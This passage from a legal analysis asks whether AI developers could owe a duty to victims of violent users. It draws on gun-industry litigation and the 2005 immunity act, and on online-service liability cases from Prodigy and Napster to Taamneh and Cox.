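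The rule about controlling other people applies to AI developers almost unchanged. A developer that can close an account has practical control over a tool, but under New York law even practical control over a person does not usually create a duty. A developer sued there could rely on that rule however good its logs were. The plaintiff's best answer is that the developer's own conduct was wrongful, which is how the Ninth Circuit and the Ohio court reasoned about the defendants before them. This argument is easier to make against an API developer than a gun maker, because a hosted model supplies something new each time it answers, while Glock supplied a pistol once. If staff believe a user is planning violence, continuing to answer him is an act by the developer, and it falls outside the ordinary sales that comment h protects. Opening an account for a stranger without investigating him probably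 counts as an ordinary sale.

The number of possible victims also remains a problem. A developer can identify a dangerous user from a log, but often not the people in danger, and a New York plaintiff must show a duty owed to her and not just to society. Doe could show this more easily than most, since she had written to OpenAI about the man stalking her. A random victim of a public attack could best argue that a duty confined to known dangerous users would produce few cases, even if nobody can say in advance who the victims will be. Such a duty would avoid limitless liability, but it would not create the relationship that the New York court required.

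Gun plaintiffs had an advantage that victims of AI misuse lack, because legislatures have listed the people who may not own guns. The courts in Ileto and Gary relied on those lists to show that arming such people was foreseeably dangerous. There is no comparable list of people who may not use a chatbot, so a court would have to decide which signs of danger should have been enough. But the New York judges deferred to a detailed system of federal gun control, and Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of AI models as "anemic", which gives judges less reason to defer.

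### Hamilton's reasons applied to open weights

Hamilton's objections to imposing a duty are mostly as strong for an open-weight developer as they were for gun makers, and some are stronger. The developer has no control over users, receives no trace requests, and cannot withdraw the model from someone it later learns is dangerous. The potential victims include everyone whom any user of any copy might harm.

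The link between developer and victim may be less remote than for most guns, because a criminal can download a model from the developer's own page. But he may use a copy that a stranger has retrained to remove its refusals, and the plaintiff may never find out which model he used. Investigators may be able to identify the model if they seize his computer. If nobody identifies it, a court is unlikely to divide the damages among developers by market share. New York and Indiana both refused to do that for guns, and New York's reason applies here too, because developers release different models and take different precautions.

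The overbreadth objection is much more serious for open-weight models. Smith & Wesson could drop one dealer and keep the others, but an open-weight developer can keep its model from a particular criminal only by withholding it from the public. If a negligence claim depends on that precaution, a jury must judge open release itself, and comment h allows courts to prevent that kind of trial. A claim that the developer skipped an inexpensive test before publishing is narrower, and the reasoning behind comment h gives the developer less protection against it.

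In Merrill v. Navegar (2001), California's Supreme Court rejected a similar broad claim, that a maker should not have sold the general public a gun especially suited to mass killing. The court treated this as an attack on the gun's design, and a state statute at the time barred such claims against gun makers. The Ninth Circuit let Ileto proceed partly because those plaintiffs objected to how Glock distributed an ordinary gun. A suit over open weights would combine the two complaints, since the danger comes from what the model can do and from giving it to everyone. Merrill would not protect an AI developer in the same way, because the statute covered only firearms and ammunition and California has since repealed it.

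Giving up control does not by itself defeat the duty in either of the 2003 decisions. Glock argued that it had no control over the pistol when Furrow fired it, and the Ninth Circuit replied that California's law of causation does not require such control. In Gary, the duty applied while each company still had the gun and could decide whom to supply. An open-weight developer is in that position until it publishes its model. It is harder to say whether the developer knows enough at that point to owe a duty under Indiana's rule, because the duty was to keep guns from people known to be dangerous, and the developer knows only that some of the people who download its model will be dangerous.

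## Gun litigation after the 2005 immunity law: Remington, Mexico and New York

Congress responded to suits like Hamilton, Ileto and Gary with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The Act bars most claims against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products, with some exceptions. Since then, plaintiffs have had to identify conduct by the company itself that fits an exception. Their cases show which claims remain when a legislature removes the general argument that a company should have supervised its customers better.

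### What the Act bars and what it allows

The Act, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars state and federal courts from hearing any "qualified civil liability action", which means a suit by any person, including a government, against a licensed maker or a seller of guns or ammunition over harm from criminal or unlawful misuse. It covers requests for injunctions as well as damages, so a city cannot avoid the Act by asking a court to order a maker to change its sales practices. Courts also had to dismiss suits already pending when the Act took effect.

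Congress wrote that it feared "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" would expand liability in ways no legislature had contemplated. Comment h of the Restatement has a similar aim, but it lets judges decide when a trade deserves protection, whereas Congress took most of that decision away from them for guns.

Two of the Act's six exceptions matter most here. The first lets a plaintiff sue a seller for negligent entrustment or for negligence per se, which means breaking a safety law whose breach counts as carelessness. The second lets a plaintiff sue a maker or seller that knowingly violated a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for legal liability. Lawyers call this the predicate exception because the suit depends on an underlying violation. The Act's examples include falsifying sales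 records and helping to sell a gun to someone the company has reasonable cause to believe cannot lawfully own one. Gary's suit survived the Act because an Indiana appeals court ruled in 2007 that the city had alleged violations of gun laws.

The other exceptions rarely help crime victims. One allows claims over defective guns, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the Act treats the crime as the only proximate cause. None of the exceptions creates a right to sue, so a victim needs a valid claim under some other law, usually state tort law, that fits an exception.

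### Negligent entrustment: a warning to a gun dealer

Many states take their rule on negligent entrustment from section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to anyone who supplies a chattel (a movable object), directly or through someone else, for another person to use. If the supplier knows or has reason to know that this person is likely to use the object in an unreasonably dangerous way because of youth, inexperience or some other characteristic, the supplier is liable for resulting physical harm to people whom the supplier should have expected its use to endanger.

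"Reason to know" is a narrower standard than "should know". Under section 12 of the same Restatement, people have reason to know a fact if a reasonable person would infer it from the information they already have, and they should know it if reasonable care would have led them to find it out. A dealer who hears a buyer slurring his words has reason to know the buyer is drunk, but section 390 does not require the dealer to investigate buyers who seem ordinary. The 2005 Act's definition of negligent entrustment uses the broader phrase, "reasonably should know", but the Act creates no claims, so a plaintiff must still meet the state's standard.

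On 25 June 2012 Janet Delana called a gun shop in Missouri. She told the manager that her daughter, Colby Weathers, was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun there the previous month and had tried to kill herself. Delana gave him Weathers's full name, birth date and social security number. She predicted that Weathers would come back once her disability payment arrived, and begged him not to sell her another gun. Two days later the manager sold Weathers a gun, and within an hour she used it to kill her father.

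These facts come from the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016). Weathers had passed the background check, and the shop trained its employees never to refuse a buyer who passed. The manager recognised her from the earlier sale and remembered that she seemed nervous and hurried. Medical evaluations indicated that he would have noticed her illness.

The court allowed Delana's claim for negligent entrustment but held that the Act barred her claim for ordinary negligence, even though both arose from the same sale. Delana had argued that Congress's stated purpose was to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals, and that the shop had contributed to this harm. The court replied that a statement of purpose cannot override the operative text, and that the specific exceptions would be pointless if plaintiffs could always plead general negligence.

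The shop had won in the trial court by arguing that a sale is not an entrustment. Two Missouri appeal decisions about cars supported that argument, reasoning that a seller gives the car up permanently. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because section 390 covers anyone who supplies an object, and the official comment includes sellers as well as lenders and donors. Missouri courts had applied the same principle in 1920 to someone who sold fireworks to two young children.

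Negligent entrustment therefore doesn't depend on continuing control. The shop had no control over Weathers or the gun once she left, but Delana could sue because of what the manager knew when he made the sale. Similarly, a developer that publishes weights cannot defeat an entrustment claim just by showing that it no longer controls them. Its better defence is that it knew nothing about the person who downloaded the weights.

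An API developer may know a lot about a user, and it can act on a warning that arrives after the account opens. If Delana had called the day after the sale, section 390 would not have required the shop to recover the gun. But when Doe wrote to OpenAI about her stalker, his account was still open, so she can argue that OpenAI supplied him with ChatGPT again each time it answered him.

Even so, Doe and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are asking courts to extend the tort. A hosted model is not obviously a chattel, because the user receives answers, not an object. The supplier must also have reason to expect dangerous use of what it supplies, so a dangerous user is not enough. A person in Weathers's condition who buys a gun is an immediate threat to those around her, but many people with severe mental illness use chatbots without hurting anyone.

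Doe can say that her stalker was already using ChatGPT to harass her, but section 390, like the rule on undertakings, requires physical harm. The Tumbler Ridge families meet that requirement but will need evidence, most likely from the logs, that OpenAI had reason to expect Van Rootselaar to use ChatGPT to prepare an attack.

Victims can seldom use negligent entrustment against gun makers. The Act allows the claim only against a "seller", which it defines as a licensed importer or dealer, or a business that sells ammunition. *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a litigation guide from the gun-control group Everytown Law, lists being a seller among the things a plaintiff must establish about the defendant. The Act also requires that the person the defendant supplied be the one who misuses the gun, and makers usually supply distributors. A maker is also much less likely than a dealer to meet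 the buyer or hear a relative's warning about her.

### Soto v. Bushmaster: the maker's own advertising

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 first-grade children and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, an AR-15-style semi-automatic rifle that his mother had bought lawfully. The families of nine of those killed sued the companies that made, distributed and sold the rifle.

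The families tried to extend negligent entrustment by arguing that all of these companies had entrusted the rifle to the public, a theory that Halloran (2019) calls novel. They said that civilians had no good use for a weapon designed for combat and that some would predictably use it for mass killing. The trial court ruled that these allegations did not fit the tort, and the Connecticut Supreme Court agreed in March 2019 (opinion reproduced by the Caselaw Access Project). The tort requires a supplier to have a specific reason to think that the person it supplies will use the object dangerously, and the families did not allege that the companies had any such reason in the case of the gunman's mother.

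The same objection would defeat a claim that an open-weight developer entrusts its model to everyone who downloads it. The risk-creation theory avoids the objection by treating the release itself as ordinary negligence. The 2005 Act barred the Sandy Hook families from making that kind of claim.

The court let one claim continue by four votes to three, according to the law firm Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). The families had brought it under Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law, alleging that the companies marketed the rifle to civilians for "offensive, military-style missions". Their complaint, quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, accused the companies of promoting the rifle's "militaristic and assaultive qualities". The court held that the Act could satisfy the predicate exception to the extent that it prohibits unethical advertising of dangerous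 products for illegal purposes, according to Justia's *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019). The dissenting judges thought that only laws specific to firearms could satisfy the exception.

The Sandy Hook families settled with Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting, for $73 million in February 2022. The company also let them release internal documents about its marketing, according to *Sandy Hook families settle for $73 million with gun maker Remington* (Collins, 2022). Remington had filed for bankruptcy in 2020, so four insurers paid the settlement. WITF's *Families of Sandy Hook victims reach $73 million settlement with Remington* (2022) reports that the sum was all the coverage available.

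Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman. Such influence would have been hard to prove, since he didn't buy the rifle himself. The insurers evidently took the risk of a verdict seriously, but their payment is weak evidence that the families would have won at trial.

The surviving claim did not require Remington to control dealers or buyers, because it concerned the company's own public statements. An AI developer that advertised a model for illegal use could face a similar claim whether it hosted the model or published the weights. Advertising that a model rarely refuses requests would be a weaker basis for a claim, because novelists and security researchers want such models for lawful reasons.

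### Mexico's suit over dealers who supplied traffickers

Mexico has only one gun shop, and most guns found at its crime scenes come from the United States. Its government sued seven major American gun makers for billions of dollars, as the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* recounts. Mexico alleged that the makers knew which dealers kept selling to traffickers and continued to supply those dealers despite warnings from the American government. These allegations were similar to what the New York judges in Hamilton had found no evidence of.

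The 2005 Act ruled out an ordinary negligence claim, so Mexico relied on the predicate exception, arguing that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' unlawful sales. A federal trial court dismissed the case, but the First Circuit revived it on appeal in 2024. The appeals court compared the gun makers to the drug company in Direct Sales v. United States (1943), whose conspiracy conviction the Supreme Court had upheld. The company had sold a doctor far more of a restricted drug than he could plausibly need and had encouraged the orders with discounts.

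The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. A 2025 Harvard Law Review comment with the same title describes Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning on three groups of allegations.

The most serious allegation was that the makers knowingly supplied rogue dealers. Kagan said that aiding and abetting usually means helping with a specific crime, and that a plaintiff who cannot name one must show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Mexico identified no particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted. Its complaint also failed to show that the makers knew who the rogue dealers were, because the makers sold through distributors. The company in Direct Sales, by contrast, had worked with one known doctor.

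Kagan also observed that, on Mexico's own account, the makers treated rogue dealers "just the same as they do law-abiding ones" (quoted in SCOTUSblog). Aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part in the wrong and try to make it succeed. A company that sells to everyone on equal terms may be indifferent to what some customers do, but indifference does not meet that test, even if the company profits from crime, as the makers allegedly did.

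Mexico's second group of allegations concerned controls that the makers could have imposed on dealers but did not. Kagan classified this as nonfeasance (a failure to act) rather than misfeasance (a wrongful act). She relied on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), where the Court found that social media companies did not aid a terrorist group by failing to remove its accounts. Inaction can amount to aiding and abetting if the defendant had an independent duty to act, for example because of a special relationship, but Mexico had not identified such a duty.

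The last group of allegations concerned design and marketing, including military-style weapons and guns with Spanish names. Kagan replied that law-abiding customers might like these products too. Mexico also complained that makers had not adopted tamper-proof serial numbers, which federal law did not require.

Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a separate opinion that plaintiffs might need an earlier finding of guilt or liability before they could use the predicate exception, a question the Court left open. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the main flaw in Mexico's case was that it blamed the whole industry without saying who had broken which law.

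The Harvard Law Review comment argues that the line between acting and failing to act is too easy to manipulate. A company that has supplied the same dealers for years can present those sales as the baseline, so that continuing to sell looks like inaction even after it learns that one of the dealers sells to criminals. A private person with no sales record who sold a gun to one of those criminals would obviously have acted. The objection is persuasive because each shipment is an act, no matter how many came before it.

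The comment also points to the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, in which two men killed ten people with a rifle from the dealer Bull's Eye Shooter Supply. According to federal audits, guns kept disappearing from the shop, but the rifle's maker, Bushmaster, allegedly continued to supply it. The victims' families sued both companies and settled for $2.5 million. Congress then added the aiding-and-abetting language to the bill that became the 2005 Act, and supporters said the language would preserve such suits. The comment concedes, however, that the sniper case involved one named dealer, while Mexico's allegations were general. The history therefore undermines the Court's reasoning about nonfeasance more than it shows that Mexico should have won.

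Mexico's defeat does limited damage to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' case. They can name the user, the attack and the victims, so their claim is specific enough, and OpenAI served the user directly. State law governs civil aiding and abetting in their case, so the Supreme Court's reading of a federal gun statute is only persuasive authority. But if they complain mainly that OpenAI failed to call the police or find the second account, a court could treat this as nonfeasance. They would then need to show an independent duty, and would again have to rely on the relationship theory.

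The plaintiffs would do better to concentrate on ChatGPT's answers. Kagan's point about treating all dealers alike would not protect a developer whose model helped one user plan an attack, because the model wrote its answers for that user. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that OpenAI knew about it.

### New York's "reasonable controls"

New York City had sued gun companies in 2000 for knowingly supplying the illegal market, relying on the state's general law against criminal nuisance. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that the Act barred the suit because the nuisance law did not regulate the gun trade. The court said that a predicate statute must expressly regulate firearms, clearly concern gun sales, or be one that courts have applied to gun sales. In 2021 the state legislature passed a statute that expressly regulated firearms.

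The statute prohibits gun companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering public safety in New York through conduct that is unlawful, or unreasonable under all the circumstances. It also requires companies that make, market, import or sell guns in the state to adopt "reasonable controls and procedures" against unlawful possession, use, marketing and sale. The Second Circuit quotes the statute's definition of these controls in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). They include screening, security and inventory practices that prevent thefts and keep guns from straw buyers, traffickers, people who cannot lawfully own guns, and people at risk of injuring themselves or others. Companies must also prevent false advertising.

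Much of this is what the Hamilton plaintiffs had asked the courts to require. It also goes beyond lists of prohibited owners, since someone like Weathers could pass a background check and still be at risk of hurting someone. Everytown Law's *Second Circuit Upholds New York's Landmark Gun Industry Accountability Law* explains that the state's attorney general, city lawyers and injured people can sue. Companies must have reasonable procedures, but they do not break the law merely because a criminal gets one of their guns.

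A trade association and 14 gun companies challenged New York's statute before anyone had enforced it against them. They argued that the state was reviving the liability that Congress had abolished, and they cited an earlier New York decision that gun makers have no duty to control third parties. The Second Circuit ruled against them in July 2025. It held that the statute fits the predicate exception because it expressly regulates firearms, and it rejected the argument that only statutes as specific as the Act's examples qualify. In the court's view, the Act does not clearly show that Congress wanted to stop state legislatures, as opposed to judges and juries, from creating new liability.

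The companies also argued that nobody could know in advance which controls were reasonable. The court answered that many laws use reasonableness as a standard and that this one gives examples. It also rejected their argument that the statute unconstitutionally burdened interstate trade.

The ruling is narrow because the companies brought a facial challenge, which required them to show that the statute could never be validly applied. The court needed only one valid application to reject the challenge, and it gave the example of a maker that knowingly fails to run background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to someone who then shoots the plaintiff. Harder cases remain open, since the statute covers reckless conduct and does not mention proximate cause, while the federal exception requires a knowing violation that proximately caused the harm.

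Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the statute "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" the federal Act. He expected companies to defeat many individual suits because plaintiffs could not prove knowledge or proximate cause. A maker that sincerely believed its controls were adequate could argue that it had not knowingly broken the law, even if a jury thought the controls were poor. If courts accept that argument, the controls requirement will matter most where a company has no controls or ignores clear evidence that its controls have failed.

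The Second Circuit refused to rehear the challenge to New York's statute on 2 December 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case on 15 June 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2026). New York's attorney general had opposed review in a *Brief in Opposition* (2026), which describes the statute as a response to a statewide gun-violence crisis. The Court's refusal leaves the statute in force without endorsing the Second Circuit's reasoning.

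Congress could still intervene. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require courts to dismiss barred suits that are pending when it becomes law and would amend the section of the 2005 Act that contains the exceptions. A duty that a state creates can therefore depend on whether Congress allows it.

### AI developers have no equivalent immunity

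The 2005 Act protects only businesses that deal in guns, ammunition and their parts, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a bill that would protect AI developers from some suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to disclose certain information about their models. The bill is not meant to cover a suit by a stranger whom a chatbot user attacked. Section 230 may offer little protection either, for the reason given in the discussion of Doe's case.

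A victim of AI misuse can therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim, which the Act denied to Delana and the Sandy Hook families. The later gun cases are an imperfect guide because their plaintiffs had to use narrow categories, such as entrustment and unfair advertising, that an AI plaintiff may not need. But a developer does not owe a duty just because it lacks immunity. The Hamilton plaintiffs lost under New York's ordinary negligence law four years before Congress passed the Act.

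Delana's claim survived because the manager sold a gun to someone he had reason to think was dangerous. The advertising claim in Soto survived because it concerned the maker's own conduct. An AI developer that keeps answering a user after a credible, specific warning is in much the same position as the manager. This supports a limited version of the knowledge theory, in which the developer must both know about the danger and supply something to the dangerous person. A plaintiff who says only that a developer could have done more to police millions of users makes an argument closer to those that failed in Hamilton and Mexico's case.

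New York's statute shows that a legislature can impose the broader duty that courts have been reluctant to create. A legislature could also require AI developers to adopt reasonable controls against violent misuse. For an API developer, these might include reviewing flagged conversations and looking for banned users who return.

The same wording in an AI statute would leave a difficult choice about open weights. If "reasonable" meant reasonable for any developer, the statute would in effect ban publishing a powerful model's weights, because the developer could not then monitor users or cut them off. If it meant reasonable given the controls a developer still has, publishing the weights would remove most of the obligation. A legislature could avoid both results by writing separate requirements for the decision to release a model, such as testing what people could do with it after removing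 its safeguards.

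## Online services that could cut users off: from Prodigy to Cox

Unlike gun makers, who rarely meet the people who fire their guns, online services deal with their users directly and can close their accounts. This makes them a closer match for API developers. American courts have been considering the legal consequences of that power since 1991, mostly in cases about defamation, music piracy and terrorism. The plaintiffs usually wanted to hold the service liable for a user's wrong, which is a different claim from negligence. But the cases show what judges expect of a company that can cut users off, and how companies behaved once control exposed them to liability.

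### CompuServe and Prodigy

Defamation law holds a publisher, such as a newspaper, liable for a false statement it prints as if it had made the statement itself, but a distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statement. When people began to sue online services over what appeared on them, judges had to decide whether a service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

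CompuServe sold access to news and discussion forums. An outside firm managed its journalism forum, which carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter produced by another company. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor because, although it could refuse to carry a publication, it had little or no control over the contents once it agreed to carry one. Rumorville went online before anyone at CompuServe could read it. The plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known about the statements.

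Prodigy kept much tighter control. It advertised itself as a family service, published rules on content, used software to screen out offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. A New York trial judge ruled in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995) that Prodigy's control made it a publisher. Prodigy argued that it could not read the 60,000 messages it received each day. The judge replied that it had chosen editorial control for the benefits and had to accept the liability too. He did not expect the ruling to make other services abandon control, because he thought customers would pay enough for moderation to cover the extra risk.

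Both companies could refuse to carry material. Prodigy lost because it had used that power and advertised that it did, so a service that did not moderate its boards would have been safer from liability. The conditions on undertaking claims exist largely to keep the law from discouraging precautions in this way.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Congress responded with section 230 in February 1996, nine months after the Prodigy decision. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A companion provision protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. The congressional report on the bill listed the Prodigy decision among those the law would overrule.

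Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating, but it also protects services that never moderate, and courts soon extended the protection to services that knew about a particular post. Someone had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and had listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received threats and repeatedly asked America Online to act. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that section 230 barred his negligence claim. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Services would also have a reason not to investigate, because what they learned could make them liable. Critics of the knowledge theory make the same objection.

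Section 230 probably gives AI developers much less protection. It covers information that another party provides, and anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. A chatbot composes its answers, so its developer looks like a provider. The two members of Congress who wrote section 230 have said that it does not protect generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in 2023 at the hearing in Gonzalez v. Google. The Supreme Court then resolved that case without interpreting section 230, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Some lawyers reply that a model only recombines text written by its users and other people. That argument has some force when a model summarises a web page or corrects a user's draft, but little when it writes a new plan.

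Section 230 does not limit federal intellectual property law, so copyright owners could keep suing online services over their users' conduct. Much of the later law on the power to cut users off comes from those lawsuits.

### Napster's power to block users

Copyright law has two main ways to hold one party liable for another's copying. Contributory infringement traditionally required knowledge of the copying and a material contribution to it. Vicarious infringement requires no knowledge, only the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. This second rule grew out of employers' liability for their workers, and courts extended it to businesses such as dance halls, whose owners profited when bands played songs without permission. Of all the rules considered so far, vicarious infringement comes closest to imposing liability for control itself.

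Napster, which launched in 1999, let people swap music files. Users listed the songs on their own computers, and Napster's software sent the file names to the company's servers, which combined them into a searchable index. When a user picked a song, the server told their computer where to find it, and the file passed directly between the two users' computers without reaching Napster's servers. Record companies sued. According to the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), as much as 87 percent of the available files may have been copyrighted.

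The appeals court had to decide only whether the record companies suing Napster were likely to win, and it thought they were. Free music attracted more users, and Napster's future income depended on that growth. Napster's website reserved a right to refuse service and close accounts for any reason, and the court held that an ability to block infringers "for any reason whatsoever" is evidence of the right and ability to supervise. Napster had also told the trial judge about its improved methods of blocking users, which she treated as nearly an admission that it could police its service. The appeals court said a company must exercise its right to police "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability.

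The judges limited this duty to what Napster could see. Napster could read the names that users gave their files but could not inspect the music, so it had to search its index and remove users. Within those limits, the trial judge insisted that Napster block every file that copyright owners had identified, even after it reported that its filters blocked 99.4 percent of them. Napster shut down in 2001 because it could not comply with the injunction.

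An API developer would easily meet the control half of this test, since it has accounts, logs and terms that let it end access. The financial half is harder to apply because a violent user usually pays the same subscription as everyone else. A more basic problem is that this is a copyright rule. General tort law makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, but it does not ordinarily make a business liable for its customers' wrongs just because it could supervise them and earned money from them.

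### Grokster and the missing index

The next file-sharing companies had no central index to police. Law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes how two of them, Grokster and StreamCast, tried to avoid Napster's fate. Grokster's software kept temporary indexes on some users' computers, known as supernodes, and sent each search to one of them. Some versions of StreamCast's program, Morpheus, had no index, and users' computers passed each search from one to the next. Neither company ran a server through which it could see searches or stop transfers.

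Two lower courts accepted this as a defence. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the companies were not vicariously liable because they did not monitor or control how people used the software, had no agreed right or current ability to supervise that use, and had no independent duty to police it. The court also rejected contributory liability because the software's design kept the companies from learning of any particular infringement in time to prevent it. The Congressional Research Service calls the case the first in which a court shielded file-sharing companies from music piracy claims.

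The Ninth Circuit also relied on the Betamax case of 1984. Sony had sold video recorders knowing that some buyers would use them to infringe copyright. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling a machine capable of substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the ruling for Grokster and StreamCast, in an opinion by Justice David Souter. The companies lost because the evidence showed that they wanted people to infringe. Under the Court's inducement rule, a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement. The plaintiff must prove that object through clear statements or other active steps. Souter did not find that the companies had kept hidden control or had been wrong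 to give control up, and he left vicarious liability undecided.

There was plenty of such evidence. StreamCast had drafted advertisements aimed at Napster's users, and its chief technology officer said, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued." Grokster arranged for people who searched the web for "Napster" to find its site. Both companies had helped users who asked about playing copyrighted films. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as use of the software grew, and most of that use was illegal.

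Souter also considered that neither company had tried to develop filters. StreamCast had even turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring. The Ninth Circuit had thought this irrelevant because the companies had no duty to monitor anyone, but Souter thought it reinforced the evidence of intent. He added in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, a court cannot hold the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses liable for contributory infringement merely because it failed to take steps to prevent infringement.

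A company that had released the same software for an honest purpose, without trying to attract Napster's users, would probably have won. Giving up control was a good defence to a claim based on control, but not to one based on what the companies said and did when they distributed the software, which was much like the advertising claim against Remington.

### Did liability drive control out of the design?

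These cases are the best available evidence on whether companies that face liability for having control redesign their products to remove it. Seltzer recounts in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that after the injunction against Napster, programmers quickly developed decentralised programs to serve the same users. Seltzer asks whether this was "nefarious" inducement or sensible risk management. A footnote in *Grokster* mentions evidence that both companies had once operated supernodes themselves, which suggests a deliberate change. Even at Napster, a co-founder had written about "the need to remain ignorant of users' real names and IP addresses".

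Aimster, another file-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges so that it could not read them. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Chicago treated this as wilful blindness, which the law equates with knowledge. Aimster's own tutorials had used copyrighted songs as examples, so the judges could infer that it strongly suspected its users were infringing copyright.

The evidence that liability caused the change in design is less clear than the sequence of events suggests. Gnutella, the technology behind Morpheus, appeared in March 2000, after the record companies had sued Napster but four months before the first injunction. Decentralised networks also had practical advantages. Souter noted that they saved the cost of servers and storage, and that a fault in one machine could not disable the whole network.

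Napster kept its index until it closed, and many of its users moved to services without one. So liability seems to have worked more by closing the company that had control than by leading a company to give control up. The same could happen with AI even if no developer changed how it released its models, because users who lose access to a hosted model can already download an open one.

Napster, though, faced an unusually strict rule that required it to use its power to the fullest extent, while negligence law requires only reasonable care. A company that keeps control and uses it sensibly can defend itself against a negligence claim, so it has less reason than Napster had to give up control. Prodigy's case adds little evidence on this point, because Congress changed the law before anyone could see whether other services would stop moderating.

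Much of the copying later moved to BitTorrent, a way of sharing files that no single company could switch off. Record companies eventually sued internet providers, which could disconnect a customer but couldn't remove songs from anyone's computer.

### Taamneh: serving a group known to be violent

On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter in the United States. They relied on a federal statute that lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They claimed that the companies had let ISIS use their platforms to recruit members, raise money and spread its views (Mayer Brown, 2023). The Ninth Circuit allowed the case to continue, but the Supreme Court unanimously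 rejected it in Twitter v. Taamneh in May 2023.

The companies knew in general that ISIS used their platforms, and the plaintiffs alleged that they had done far too little about it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The lower courts had used a test with three elements and six factors. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court thought that applying this test rigidly could be inadequate for claims about internet platforms, and relied instead on the basic idea behind it.

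Under that approach, the plaintiffs' case was too weak. ISIS used the same services as everyone else, and the companies' recommendation software matched its videos to interested viewers as it did any others. Nothing connected the companies specifically to the Reina attack. The remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, but Thomas saw no duty requiring communication services to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illegal ends. He accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations, but thought that even then, inaction so remote from the attack would not be knowing and substantial help.

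Thomas cited Doe v. GTE (2003), which is closer to a negligence suit against an AI developer. People had secretly filmed college athletes undressing in locker rooms and sold the videos through websites that GTE hosted. The athletes argued that GTE should have stopped the sellers. The federal appeals court in Chicago noted that the athletes had cited no decision requiring a service provider to take reasonable care to prevent injury to third parties, and it compared web hosts to delivery companies. It also rejected a negligent entrustment theory because GTE had supplied a service rather than a chattel.

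OpenAI can raise both objections against Jane Doe and the Tumbler Ridge families. The plaintiffs' best reply is that ChatGPT wrote the stalker's reports and its own answers to Van Rootselaar, whereas GTE had no part in making the videos.

### Cox: 163,148 notices and 32 terminations

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave online services a reason to cut users off. Its "safe harbours" protect a service from copyright damages if it adopts and reasonably implements a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The Act does not require a service to monitor its users.

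Some of the safe harbours exclude a service that profits directly from infringement it has the "right and ability to control". Courts have held that such control requires more than the ability to remove material. As Ochoa explains, the law requires these services to remove infringing material when they learn of it, so if removal proved control, a service could not meet one condition without failing the other. A legislature that tied an AI developer's liability to control would need to avoid the same conflict.

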